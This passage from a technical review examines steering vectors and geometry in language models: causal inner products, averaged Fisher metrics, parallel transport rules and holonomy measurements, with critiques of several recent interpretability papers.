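Park, Choe and Veitch tested the proposal on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, such as verb to past tense, singular to plural and English to French. Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs of single-token words. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the difference between the pair's two word vectors onto it. For every concept except thing-to-part (e.g. "bus" and "seats"), these differences lined up with the direction much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs. Directions built from word pairs also worked as probes. The French-to-Spanish direction separated hidden states for French Wikipedia text from those for Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male-to-female direction did not.

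Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but related concepts, such as the verb forms, were not. Surprisingly, the Euclidean inner product showed this pattern almost as well in LLaMA-2. Only the causal inner product showed it in Gemma-2B.

The steering test used 15 prompts generated by ChatGPT-4, such as "Long live the", for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" as the most likely next word. Adding multiples of the male-to-female vector, Cov(γ)⁻¹β, to the final hidden state raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" nearly unchanged. This supports the choice of vector. However, adding a fixed vector at the final layer changes the log-odds between two tokens by the same amount for every prompt, so the 15 prompts count as only one observation, and the test measures a property of the unembedding vectors.

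One of their checks is also less independent than it looks. They verify that v_W·γ and v_Z·γ are uncorrelated over LLaMA-2's vocabulary for gender and language, as the assumption requires. But with v = Cov(γ)⁻¹β, the covariance of these two quantities is

β_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ β_Z = β_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ β_Z,

which is the causal inner product of the two probes. The check repeats the finding that the two concepts are perpendicular.

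### Orthogonality where it should not appear

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* is a critique of this work and of a sequel on hierarchical concepts, such as "mammal" within "animal". It applies the original code to categories that should not be perpendicular. Words for joy came out perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although opposites would be expected to have a negative inner product. Nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also came out perpendicular. Replacing the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers gave the same pattern.

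The explanation is partly whitening and partly high dimension. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any made-up hierarchy of concepts would pass the test. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In d dimensions, their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, about 0.016 for LLaMA-2. A reader adds in a comment that the sequel's best-known figure computes its axes from the same words it displays, which nearly guarantees where the mammal words appear.

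Related concepts were far from perpendicular in the LLaMA-2 results, but much of that structure may come from shared words. If all word vectors were random and of equal length, "French minus English" and "German minus French" would still have a cosine of −0.5 wherever the two word lists used the same French words. Park, Choe and Veitch note that English-to-French is nearly perpendicular to German-to-Spanish, "which does not share French". A better candidate for structure that random vectors lack is the overlap between capitalization and several of the language pairs, which they trace to German capitalizing its nouns, but this is only one pattern among 27 concepts.

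The critique therefore shows that near-orthogonality is not evidence that a model has learned anything. It weakens the second view less, because that view needs a way to convert probes to vectors and doesn't depend on unrelated concepts being surprisingly perpendicular. The critique also doesn't explain the Wikipedia test or the agreement between held-out word pairs, since random unembedding vectors would give no reason to expect either result. Its conclusion that making opposites perpendicular "makes steering both ways impossible" goes too far. If joy and sadness have perpendicular vectors, adding joy minus sadness still raises the odds of joyful words relative to sad ones, and subtracting it lowers them.

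Two of its smaller objections are harder to answer. The method works only for concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness and sycophancy. Also, a pair like "king" and "queen" may differ in more than one concept, since both are also playing cards.

### The Fisher metric at λ = 0

The causal inner product came from an assumption about vocabulary statistics, but it has a simple place in the geometry of predictions. At λ = 0, every logit λ·γ_y is zero, so every token is equally likely. The Fisher metric there is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the uniform distribution:

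H(0) = Cov(γ), with γ drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

If the output layer adds no separate bias to the logits, the causal inner product is thus the Fisher metric at one position, used for every hidden state. That position is an odd choice because there LLaMA-2 would be spreading its prediction evenly over 32,000 tokens, which no ordinary text would lead it to do.

Freezing the metric at the origin can still give a good steering vector. In the fourteen-word model, H(0) is 0.29 times the identity, so it keeps the direction of the male-to-female probe, (1, 0). Steering along (1, 0) leaves the odds of French against English unchanged in every context. The local metric at (1, 1) gives (1, −0.41), which changes those odds, so the frozen metric is the better of the two if the aim is to preserve off-target log-odds.

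This success depends on a balanced vocabulary. Suppose the four-word model had three tokens with the vector of "reine", perhaps because its tokenizer kept more French feminine nouns whole. The covariance at λ = 0 then has 8/9 on the diagonal and 2/9 off it, and the probe (1, 0) becomes (1, −0.25). Steering towards female words now also pushes towards English, even though only the number of tokens has changed. Real vocabularies contain many such accidents. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, and its tokens for the French words "bas" and "est" also serve as pieces of "basalt" and "estuary".

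The other objection, from Park, Nief and colleagues, is that logit differences are not probabilities, and the LLaMA-2 experiment illustrates this. As the steering strength rose, "queen" became the most likely word after "Long live the", but "lady", "woman" and "women" also entered the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word was "woman". The vector's multipliers are the same for every sentence, so words that were not alternatives to "king" gain as well.

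This objection applies to fixed vectors in general, since no choice of M makes those multipliers depend on the context. How much it matters varies. Park, Nief and colleagues found that adding the average difference between two sets of hidden states often kept the total probability of the relevant word pairs steady, and in those cases it also kept off-target divergence low, although the ranking of off-target words could still shift a good deal. For someone who cares about probabilities, though, λ = 0 is a poor place to measure the effect of a step. The obvious alternative is to average over contexts that occur in practice.

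### Pooling predictions is not averaging the metric

One might do this by drawing words as they occur in text instead of uniformly from the vocabulary. Pick a context at random, draw the next token from the model's prediction, and compute the covariance of γ over many such draws. For a single context,

E[γγᵀ | λ] = H(λ) + φ(λ)φ(λ)ᵀ,

where φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] is the dual map. Averaging over contexts and subtracting E[φ]E[φ]ᵀ gives

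Cov(γ) = E[H(λ)] + Cov(φ(λ)).

The first term is the average Fisher metric, which measures the uncertainty that remains after the model has read the context. The second measures how much the expected word varies across contexts. A small steering step changes one prediction at a time, so only the first term is relevant to the size of that change.

The second term can be much larger than the first. For example, the four-word model might have two equally common contexts, λ = (2, 0) and λ = (−2, 0), one strongly favoring female words and the other male words. When the contexts are pooled, the four words are equally likely, so the variance of the first coordinate is 1. But the Fisher value is only sech²(2) ≈ 0.07 in each context, and the other 0.93 comes from the difference between the contexts. The pooled metric therefore overstates the model's sensitivity to a small step along this axis by a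 factor of about 14. For a step of 0.1, it gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, while the actual divergence is about 0.00035 nats.

The gap is likely to be widest in good models. If the unembedding vectors stay fixed and the pooled predictions match overall word frequencies, the total covariance is also fixed, and a model that uses context better has less of it in the first term and more in the second.

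The pooled metric overstates sensitivity along the gender axis but is correct along the language axis. This uneven error can change steering directions, which an error by a constant factor would not do. For example, the mixed probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 1) under the pooled metric and about (14, 1) under the averaged one.

Correlations in the text cause a worse error. Suppose the two contexts are λ = (2, −2), where "queen" is likely, and λ = (−2, 2), where "roi" is likely. The pooled covariance now has 1 on the diagonal and −0.93 off it, so the male-to-female probe (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.93). Adding this vector shifts the text toward French almost as fast as toward female words. The average Fisher metric is 0.07 times the identity, so it leaves the direction at (1, 0). Park, Choe and Veitch sampled words from the vocabulary to avoid this kind of problem, because they expected fewer accidental correlations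 there than in natural text. Averaging H avoids the problem here while still using real contexts.

### Which average

"The average metric" is ambiguous because matrices have several means. If two contexts have metrics diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1), the arithmetic mean is 0.505 times the identity, the geometric mean is 0.1 times the identity, and the harmonic mean (the inverse of the average inverse) is about 0.02 times the identity. The estimated squared length of a step is therefore about 25 times larger under the arithmetic mean than under the harmonic mean.

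The arithmetic mean of the metric, E[H], is the right average for measuring the KL divergence that steering causes. If we add the same small δ in every context, the average KL divergence is ½ δᵀE[H]δ. The fixed vector that changes the probe's reading by a given amount with the least average KL divergence is therefore a multiple of E[H]⁻¹β.

Converting the probe with the harmonic mean of H gives E[H⁻¹]β, which is the average of the vectors H(λ)⁻¹β obtained by converting it separately in each context. This suits someone who wants a typical local conversion of the probe. But H⁻¹ is very large where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next word, so a few such contexts can dominate the average. Where H has no inverse, the result depends on which small multiple of the identity is added to make H invertible.

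The inverse of a geometric mean of metrics is the geometric mean of their inverses, so the result is the same whether one averages the metrics on steering vectors or the corresponding inner products on probes. This isn't true of the arithmetic mean. An arithmetic mean of metrics on hidden states corresponds to a harmonic mean of the inner products on probes, so a proposal to use the arithmetic mean has to specify which of the two to average.

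The choice of mean can affect the direction as well as the scale. Suppose one context has the metric diag(1, 1) and another has diag(0.01, 1), roughly the four-word model's metrics at λ = (0, 0) and λ = (3, 0). The table shows the result for the probe (1, 1) under each mean. The last column gives the KL divergence averaged over the two contexts for the same change in the probe's reading, relative to the best fixed vector.

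| Mean | Averaged metric | Steering direction | Relative average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | diag(0.505, 1) | (2, 1) | 1.00 |
| Geometric | diag(0.1, 1) | (10, 1) | 1.27 |
| Harmonic | diag(0.02, 1) | (50.5, 1) | 1.45 |

All three means can fail at once. With the earlier pair, diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1), each mean leaves the direction of the probe (1, 1) unchanged. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a step in that direction causes 25.5 times as much divergence as the best local step in either context. The best local step is close to (0, 1) in the first context and (1, 0) in the second, so the average of the two works poorly in both.

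An averaged metric also depends on which contexts are averaged. In the fourteen-word model, the off-diagonal entry of H is 0.14 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and −0.14 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Averaging H over all four positions cancels this entry, and the male-to-female probe becomes (1, 0). Averaging over only (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where female goes with English and male with French, gives (1, 0.41). Correlations in the corpus can therefore still affect an averaged Fisher metric, though less than they affect pooled covariance.

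### Averaged metrics in use

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use an averaged metric to keep steered text close to what the unsteered model would write. To raise a reward, such as the score from a model of human preferences, they search for a separate vector u_t to add to the final hidden state at each token position t of the response to a given prompt. At each position they subtract a penalty of ½ u_tᵀF̄_t u_t, where F̄_t is the arithmetic mean of the Fisher metric over texts that the unsteered model wrote up to that point. They estimate F̄_t from the first 16 or 32 responses and then leave it fixed.

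They also bound the error from freezing the metric. Steering at the current position changes the metric by changing the prediction there, and earlier steering changes it by changing the preceding text. The first error is at most a constant times the length of u_t, and the second is at most a constant times the total length of the earlier steering vectors. Small steering vectors therefore leave the averaged metric nearly correct. But the second constant grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so the guarantee is weak for vectors of practical size.

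The method had the highest mean reward, or tied for it, in six of seven model-task combinations. Entesari and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the unsteered model on 100 prompts with the 1.2-billion-parameter model LFM2.5, summed over responses of up to 512 tokens.

| Penalty | Reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged Fisher metric | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| None | 9.31 | 162.2 |
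| KL divergence itself, estimated from samples | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Squared Euclidean length | 8.39 | 0.92 |

The averaged metric clearly beat having no penalty. The comparison with Euclidean length is less informative, because that penalty was evidently strong enough to prevent almost any steering, and a weaker one might have done better. The averaging covered only continuations of a single prompt at a single position, so every new prompt got its own metric. This is good evidence that a metric can be held fixed across similar contexts, but it did not test whether one metric works for all contexts.

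Picozzi tested whether a steering vector could be reused on new prompts to make models prefer true statements or be less sycophantic, using four models of 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He learned one vector from four "donor" prompts, using the Fisher metric averaged over four separate reference prompts to limit side effects, and then added it on eight unseen prompts without recomputing anything. The average effect was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, aim and strength. At equal effect on the donor prompts, the vector changed the models' predictions on continuations of the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than Euclidean steering did, as measured by KL divergence.

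The vector built from the averaged Fisher metric also beat a vector built from the Fisher metric of the donor prompts alone, by a factor of at least two. Both vectors used a Fisher metric, so the difference came from the choice of contexts. But Picozzi measured the side effects on continuations of the same four prompts that went into the average. An averaged metric limits side effects in the contexts it averages over, but these results don't show how far that extends to other contexts. They also don't compare one averaged metric with a metric recomputed for each prompt.

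### Averaging through the earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the metric to average is G(h) = JᵀHJ. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses something close to this average, but to find a model's features rather than to steer with a known one. The method first whitens the hidden states at each layer. It then computes E[JᵀJ] over a dataset, where J is the Jacobian from one layer to the next, and uses the eigenvectors of this matrix as a new basis. Directions with large eigenvalues have a large average effect on the next layer, and the method drops those with almost no effect. In a variant, J runs all the way to the final layer. E[JᵀJ] is then an averaged pullback metric, but it measures change at the final layer by Euclidean length, whereas G uses H.

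In a small image classifier, the method found one direction at each layer that was almost solely responsible for telling animals from vehicles, whereas principal component analysis spread the distinction over several directions. Used as a probe, the direction in the final layer was nearly as accurate as the whole network.

The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. The basis was about as interpretable as the one from principal component analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80–95% of the interactions between layers with only a moderate loss of accuracy, but they could do nearly the same with principal components. Their sparsity results were better in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model. The variant that goes to the final layer gave similar results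 on the models where they tried it. They conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from assuming that a model has no more features than dimensions. An eigenbasis of a d × d matrix contains only d directions, and language models may have many more features. Averaging could also have caused the failure. They note that the singular vectors of the Jacobian give the sparsest interactions for any single input, but their basis for the whole dataset is a guess that they haven't proved optimal. If the important directions differ between contexts, averaging could mix them together. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. In either case, the failure is only indirect evidence against the second view, which uses an averaged metric to convert a known probe and doesn't require the metric's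 eigenvectors to be meaningful.

Averaging at earlier layers has a more basic problem. Adding the matrices G(h) and G(h′) entry by entry assumes that a vector at h and the vector with the same coordinates at h′ are the same vector. The log-odds formula justifies this at the final layer, but earlier layers have no such formula. If we changed their coordinates by a smooth nonlinear map and undid the change in the next layer, the model's predictions would stay the same, but the averaged metric would generally describe a different geometry. Each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state, which partly justifies using the usual coordinates and treating addition in them as meaningful, but doesn't guarantee that later layers will process the same added vector in the same way in two different contexts.

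## The view that directions must be transported between contexts

On the third view, a concept has its own steering vector at each hidden state, and these vectors count as the same direction only under a rule for carrying a vector from one hidden state to another. The first two views already use such a rule implicitly. Adding one fixed v in every context treats vectors at different hidden states as the same whenever all d of their components are equal.

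Whether two vectors at different hidden states have the same components depends on the coordinates. In the fourteen-word model, suppose the vector at the hidden state (0, 0) and the vector at (1, 1) are both (1, 0) in the λ coordinates. The dual map φ gives equally good coordinates for the same predictions, but in those coordinates the first vector is (0.29, 0) and the second is (0.35, 0.14), which points in a different direction. The disagreement arises because the change from λ to φ is nonlinear. A linear change, such as the shear used earlier, could not cause it.

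The Fisher metric does not by itself determine which vector at (1, 1) corresponds to a given vector at (0, 0). It gives the lengths of vectors at both points, but an ellipse of vectors at (1, 1) has the same length as the original. Choosing among them requires a connection, a rule for when vectors at neighbouring points count as the same. Parallel transport applies that rule along a path.

### Three rules at the final layer

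The primal rule leaves the numbers alone in the λ coordinates, so v stays v. The dual rule leaves them alone in the φ coordinates. Since a small step v changes φ by H(λ)v, the vector v at λ₀ becomes

H(λ₁)⁻¹H(λ₀)v

at λ₁. These rules belong to the primal and dual straight lines, which Park, Nief and colleagues describe as coming from specific affine connections.

The third rule, the Levi-Civita connection, is derived from the metric. *Mathematics of Spacetime* (2026) explains that it preserves the length of every vector it transports and the angle between any two vectors transported together. Other connections also do this, because an arbitrary extra rotation along the way leaves lengths and angles unchanged. The Levi-Civita connection is the only one of these with zero torsion, which means that if two small steps are each transported along the other, the parallelogram they trace closes,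 up to much smaller errors.

In the four-word model, moving the first axis vector from λ₁ = 0 to λ₁ = 2 multiplies it by 1 under the primal rule, by 14.2 under the dual rule and by 3.76 under the Levi-Civita rule. A step of 0.01 along that axis at λ₁ = 0 therefore has three copies at λ₁ = 2, and comparing them with the small-step formulas shows what each rule holds fixed.

| | Step size | Change in log-odds of female against male | Change in female share (percentage points) | KL divergence (millionths of a nat) |
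|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step at λ₁ = 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Primal copy | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 3.5 |
| Dual copy | 0.142 | 0.283 | 0.50 | 708 |
| Levi-Civita copy | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.13 | 50 |

The primal copy has the same effect on the log-odds, the dual copy has the same effect on the probabilities, and the Levi-Civita copy disturbs the prediction by the same amount. The Levi-Civita factor of 3.76 is the square root of 14.2, midway between the other two factors on a logarithmic scale. This reflects the general fact that the Levi-Civita connection is the average of the primal and dual connections.

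In this example, all three rules give the same direction and differ only in length. With the ten neutral words, they give different directions too. The dual rule transports the vector (1, 0) at the origin to about (0.99, −0.41) at the point (1, 1), a turn of about 22 degrees in the λ coordinates. Dual steering moved in this same direction from (1, 1), because when one probe β is used in every context, the dual rule transports the vectors H(λ)⁻¹β that the metric produces from it into one another.

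Transporting v by the primal rule and w by the dual rule preserves their Fisher inner product, because the H(λ₁) in the inner product cancels the H(λ₁)⁻¹ in the transported w. Neither rule preserves inner products when applied to both vectors.

### When the route matters

The primal and dual rules depend only on the two endpoints, so the route between them does not matter. Under the Levi-Civita rule, the result can depend on the route. *Sharp Concentration Bounds for Bundle-Valued Statistics on Manifolds* (2026) shows that the difference between two routes equals the change in a vector carried around the closed loop that goes out by one route and back by the other, which is called the holonomy of the loop. According to *A Flat Connection* (2026), the holonomy of a small loop is roughly the curvature of the connection times the area inside, so a flat connection has no holonomy around any loop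 that can shrink to a point.

A metric can vary with position and still be flat in this sense. In the four-word model, replace each λᵢ by uᵢ = arcsin(tanh λᵢ). A small step in λᵢ changes uᵢ by sech λᵢ times the step, which equals the step's Fisher length, so the Fisher metric is the identity matrix everywhere in the new coordinates. The model's predictions therefore form a flat square with sides of length π, and Levi-Civita transport within it doesn't depend on the route. The metric varies in the λ coordinates only because they stretch the square out to infinity.

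The ten neutral words add a little curvature. If we carry a vector from (0, 0) to (1, 1), once through (1, 0) and once through (0, 1), the two results differ by an angle of about 2 degrees under the Fisher metric.

A model with only three tokens, "Paris", "Berlin" and "the", shows how large the effect can get. We can plot each prediction at the point (2√p₁, 2√p₂, 2√p₃), where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the tokens' probabilities. The squares of these coordinates add up to 4 and no coordinate is negative, so the possible predictions cover an eighth of a sphere of radius 2. Distance along the sphere equals Fisher distance. At each of the three corners, one token has a probability of 1.

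We can picture this eighth on a globe, with "the" at the North Pole and "Paris" and "Berlin" on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other. Suppose we start at the pole with an arrow that points down the meridian towards "Paris", and carry it without ever turning it. When we reach "Paris", the arrow points south. It still points south after we walk along the equator to "Berlin". When we return to the pole, it points back down the meridian towards "Berlin". The arrow has rotated by 90 degrees, so a small step from "the" towards "Paris" has become a small step from "the" towards "Berlin".

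The area confirms the angle. On a sphere of radius 1, transport around a triangle of shortest paths rotates a vector by the triangle's area, which *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026) derives from the Gauss–Bonnet theorem, and an eighth of that sphere has an area of π/2. The radius doesn't affect the angle. (A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so no hidden state lies on the edge itself. Loops close to the edge turn the vector by nearly 90 degrees.)

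On the same loop, with the same metric, the primal and dual rules bring every vector back unchanged.

### What a global direction means under each rule

A connection can carry any vector from one context to another, so having one does not make a concept global. The claim to test is that a vector that changes a concept in one context still changes that concept after it is carried to another. Only measurement can show whether concept vectors change between contexts, for instance during a conversation.

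Under the primal rule, a concept has a global direction if its steering vectors at all hidden states are multiples of one vector v, which is the first view's global steering vector. Under the dual rule, the steering vectors may differ as long as H(λ) maps each of them to a multiple of one β, so a global direction is a global probe. Neither flat rule adds a new kind of global direction. Choosing between them amounts to choosing between steering vectors and probes, so the third view under a flat rule restates the first view.

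The Levi-Civita rule adds the requirement that transport around every loop return a concept's vector to itself or to a multiple of itself. No vector on the three-token sphere meets this requirement. In higher dimensions a vector can meet it if the loops rotate only other directions, but with a generic curved metric none does. If this rule were compulsory, a position-dependent metric would usually rule out global directions. The step from "the metric varies" to "directions must twist" therefore depends on choosing the Levi-Civita connection, and the metric's variation is not a reason to choose it.

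Preserving the KL divergence caused by a step justifies rescaling a direction between contexts, but it gives no further reason to prefer Levi-Civita transport. In the four-word model, keeping the direction (1, 0) and rescaling it to preserve its Fisher length gives the same factor of 3.76. A defence of Levi-Civita transport also needs a reason to preserve angles, such as the Fisher angle between gender and language, in every context. It is hard to see why that angle should stay the same. It measures how much the two steps overlap in their effect on one prediction, and the fourteen-word model gave a good reason for the overlap to change, because both steps favour "reine" at (1, 1).

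The case for the primal rule is much better at the final layer, because logits are linear in λ and in no other coordinates (apart from linear changes of λ). The dual rule keeps the change in probabilities the same across contexts, but near the edge of the space some changes are impossible. A step that adds 5 percentage points to the female share at 50% cannot be taken at 98%, because the share would exceed 100%.

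At an earlier layer, the output does not directly determine which vectors count as the same in different contexts. One option is to apply the primal rule through J, the Jacobian of the map from that layer to the final hidden state. Two vectors then count as the same if they move the final hidden state by the same amount, so v₁ solves J(h₁)v₁ = J(h₀)v₀. This requires a J that is safe to invert, and it defines sameness entirely by effects on the next token. Another option is to apply the dual rule, and a third is to compare the vectors' coordinates at the earlier layer, as most people who steer models do. These methods can give different directions whenever J changes between contexts.

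The Levi-Civita rule also needs a path to transport a direction along, and no continuous path of hidden states connects two separate prompts. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, raises this problem for the final hidden states at successive tokens, because any path from one to the next passes through states that the model never produced. Modenbach therefore transports vectors only around tiny loops at a single state.

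The connection in that work shows how freely a connection can be chosen. It depends on the embeddings of the two most likely tokens, and its strength is 4p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. The curvature is therefore zero when the model is certain of the next token and greatest when its probability is split equally between two tokens. Modenbach tested the connection on chess positions with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and then with a held-out Mistral model. The rotations around small loops aligned with probes for particular pieces on particular squares, and they clustered by region of the board. A connection unrelated to the three rules above can thus carry meaningful information about a model, which is another reason to require an argument before treating any single rule as the geometry of the model's representations.

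### Transport before language-model steering

Volpi and Malagò (2019) applied the idea of transporting directions to word embeddings in *Natural Alpha Embeddings*, before the debate about steering. In the models they studied, each word has a vector that determines a softmax distribution over the words likely to appear near it. Each word therefore corresponds to a point in a space of distributions, and the difference between "king" and "queen" is a vector attached to one of those points. To test whether "man" and "woman" differ in the same way, they transport both difference vectors to a common reference distribution, subtract one from the other, and measure the remainder with the Fisher metric.

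Their rule contains a number α, which information geometers use to index a family of connections. Setting α to 1 gives the primal rule, −1 the dual rule and 0 Levi-Civita. At α = 1 the transported difference is just u_queen − u_king. If the reference is also the uniform distribution and the Fisher metric there treats all directions alike, the method reduces to the familiar arithmetic on word vectors. That arithmetic is therefore one member of a family, and its successful uses implicitly chose both a metric and a connection.

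Volpi and Malagò tested different values of α on word similarity, using vectors trained on English Wikipedia. With 200-dimensional vectors, the ordinary cosine had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings on WordSim-353, a standard benchmark. The Fisher version reached 0.67 at α = −5, which is far from all three rules above. The choice can therefore matter in practice, but this result doesn't show which connection is right. The two methods differ in their metric as well as in α, and the reported α is the one that scored best on that benchmark.

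The other precedent comes from image generation. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many steps, and adding a suitable vector to the half-finished picture can edit the result. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found such vectors from the Jacobian J of the map f from the noisy picture x to the features in the middle of the network. They measured a step in x by how far it moves the features, so their metric is JᵀJ, a pullback metric like G but with Euclidean length in place of H. Adding the vectors that moved the features furthest often changed something recognizable in the picture.

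Someone then has to look at the edited pictures to find out what each vector does. To avoid repeating this for every picture, Park, Kwon and colleagues wanted a vector that turns straight hair curly in one portrait to work in another. They push the vector forward to the features with J, project it onto the main directions in which the second picture's features can move, and pull it back to the second picture. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) had already used the same projection to edit a single picture in several successive steps.

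They call this parallel transport, but it has no path and no holonomy, because they assume that the feature space is flat. A vector in that space changes only when it is projected. The procedure assumes that directions are global at one layer of the network and that the Jacobian can translate them for another. Volpi and Malagò similarly shift vectors through a larger flat space and then project them onto the space the model can reach.

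Transporting directions between contexts has limits. Park, Kwon and colleagues recommend it between pictures with comparable local geometry, and they found that the main directions of different pictures became less similar as the model removed the noise.

### An atlas instead of a dictionary

Interpretability researchers often look for a dictionary, a single list of feature directions that explains a layer in every context. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) proposes replacing it with an atlas, in which each region of a language model's hidden states has a chart with its own features, and fitted maps translate between neighbouring charts. If translating a feature around a loop of charts does not return it unchanged, an effect called holonomy, then no choice of local coordinates can make all the translations trivial at once.

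The main experiment uses about 200,000 hidden states from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which the model computed while reading encyclopedia articles, web text and code. Javidnia sorts them into 128 clusters and links clusters whose centres are close. Within each cluster, principal component analysis picks 32 perpendicular directions as local coordinates. For two linked clusters u and v, Javidnia takes the hidden states near the border, writes them in both sets of coordinates and fits a linear map from the first set to the second. The nearest rotation to this map (possibly with a reflection) is the transport Q. A second rotation, P, comes only from the overlap between the two sets of directions and serves as a reference. The product PᵀQ is the defect of the link, and it equals the identity when the two rotations agree. Multiplying the defects around a loop gives the holonomy h, which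 Javidnia reports as

D = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k),

where k = 32 and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The largest connected group of clusters contained 84 independent loops. Their mean D was 0.554, the same value that rotating every direction by 46 degrees would give. Some of the links rest on poorly determined maps. As Javidnia removed more of these links, the mean fell to 0.456, equivalent to a 38-degree rotation, but only 17 loops were left. Part of the original figure therefore came from bad fits, and too few loops remained to show where the decline would end.

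The mean stayed between 0.537 and 0.576 when Javidnia varied the number of clusters from 64 to 256 and the number of local coordinates from 16 to 32. It was 0.546 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Within Llama, the mean was 0.668 at layer 4, fell to 0.430 at layer 12 and rose in later layers.

As a control, Javidnia replaced the 32 learned directions in each cluster with random ones and repeated the calculation. The mean rose to 1.002. Javidnia concludes that the measurement responds to learned structure and is not an artifact that any set of perpendicular directions would produce. That is correct, but the control does not show that 0.554 reflects a real twist. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, note that for a completely random rotation ‖h − I‖ has a typical size of √(2k), which is a D of 1. The control therefore shows that random directions produce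 random rotations and that learned directions give a lower D. Showing a real twist would require processing data whose true holonomy is zero in the same way and getting a much lower result.

### What the atlas measures

Defects appear because neighbouring clusters vary along different subspaces, so 32 coordinates from one cluster can't fully describe the other. If the 32 directions in each cluster spanned the same subspace, the fitted map and the reference rotation would agree, apart from a tiny effect of regularization, and the defect would vanish. The defects are therefore a good reason to doubt that one small set of directions explains the whole layer. But all the clusters lie in the same 3,072-dimensional space, and the experiment doesn't measure the direction of any particular concept in that space. Gender, for example, could have exactly the same vector in every cluster without changing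 any of Javidnia's numbers.

The product of defects around a loop can also depend on arbitrary choices of coordinates. Javidnia proves that the size of the holonomy doesn't depend on the coordinates chosen in each cluster, but the proof assumes that a defect maps one cluster's coordinates to the next cluster's, whereas PᵀQ goes from u to v and back to u. The product therefore combines matrices written in different coordinate systems, and reversing the sign of one principal component can change the result. The averages may well be insensitive to these choices, but the dependence makes it difficult to interpret the holonomy of a given loop as the twist of a feature carried around it.

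The measured holonomy is also not the curvature of the Fisher metric, because the transports come from the positions of hidden states, and both the principal components and the rotations rely on Euclidean angles. Javidnia uses information about the output only in a separate analysis of interference, which averages gradients of the prediction loss within each cluster to decide which overlaps between features matter. If every unembedding vector of the model changed but the states at layer 16 stayed fixed, the Fisher metric would change and the measured holonomy would not. Javidnia also says that the holonomy is relative to the fitted transports and the chosen reference, and does not prove anything about the topology of an underlying continuous space.

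Grant and Wang ran more demanding controls on a similar quantity. They fitted rotations between small groups of hidden states for paraphrased facts in four models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, and multiplied the rotations around each of 11 loops. On Javidnia's scale their results range from 0.63 to 0.78. They then shuffled which paraphrase belonged to which fact, within each type of fact, and refitted everything. The real loops had slightly more holonomy than the shuffled ones in all four models, but no difference was statistically significant. The holonomy, measured by ‖h − I‖, also shrank as they added data, from between 3.1 and 4.4 with two samples in each group to between 2.2 and 2.8 with six.

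This is more a warning about the method than evidence that the true holonomy is zero. Six samples are too few to determine a rotation in eight dimensions, and shuffling preserves any twist that belongs to the type of fact rather than to a single fact. Javidnia used at least 256 hidden states per link, and the estimates stabilized. For one loop, D was 0.486 with 256 resampled states per link, 0.448 with 512 and 0.445 with 4,000, so small-sample noise is unlikely to explain most of the 0.554. The mismatch between subspaces remains the more likely source, since extra samples would not remove it.

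### Loops in the input

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, start from inputs instead of clusters of hidden states. They arrange 12 slightly altered versions of an image in a small circle and test whether an image classifier's features twist along it. The advantage over the atlas is that the path consists of inputs the network can process. For each pair of neighbouring points, they collect similar examples and find the rotation that best aligns the features at one point with those at the other. They then multiply the rotations around the circle.

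The scores they report are tiny on a scale with a maximum of 1. A small network trained on handwritten digits scored about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Networks with their nonlinearities removed, which should score zero, scored 3 × 10⁻⁷ in one test, and a loop of almost no size scored 2 × 10⁻⁷.

This is because the published algorithm uses the same examples, with the same centre, for both ends of each link, so it aligns a cloud of points with itself. The best rotation is then the identity for any network. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis present zero holonomy as a special property of linear networks, but their proof uses only the fact that the two clouds coincide, which the algorithm guarantees in every case. One difference is larger than the rounding errors. A network that handles shifted images inconsistently scored 3 × 10⁻⁴, against 8 × 10⁻⁷ for one that handles them consistently, and the algorithm as printed does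 not account for that gap.

When they chose separate examples for the two ends, the digit network's score rose from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.222. They regard the higher figure as an artifact of comparing mismatched examples, and they may be right. But the rule for matching features at neighbouring points is the connection, and changing that rule, with the same network and images, increased the measured holonomy by a factor of more than 300,000.

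## The view that linear structure holds only where the metric is nearly constant

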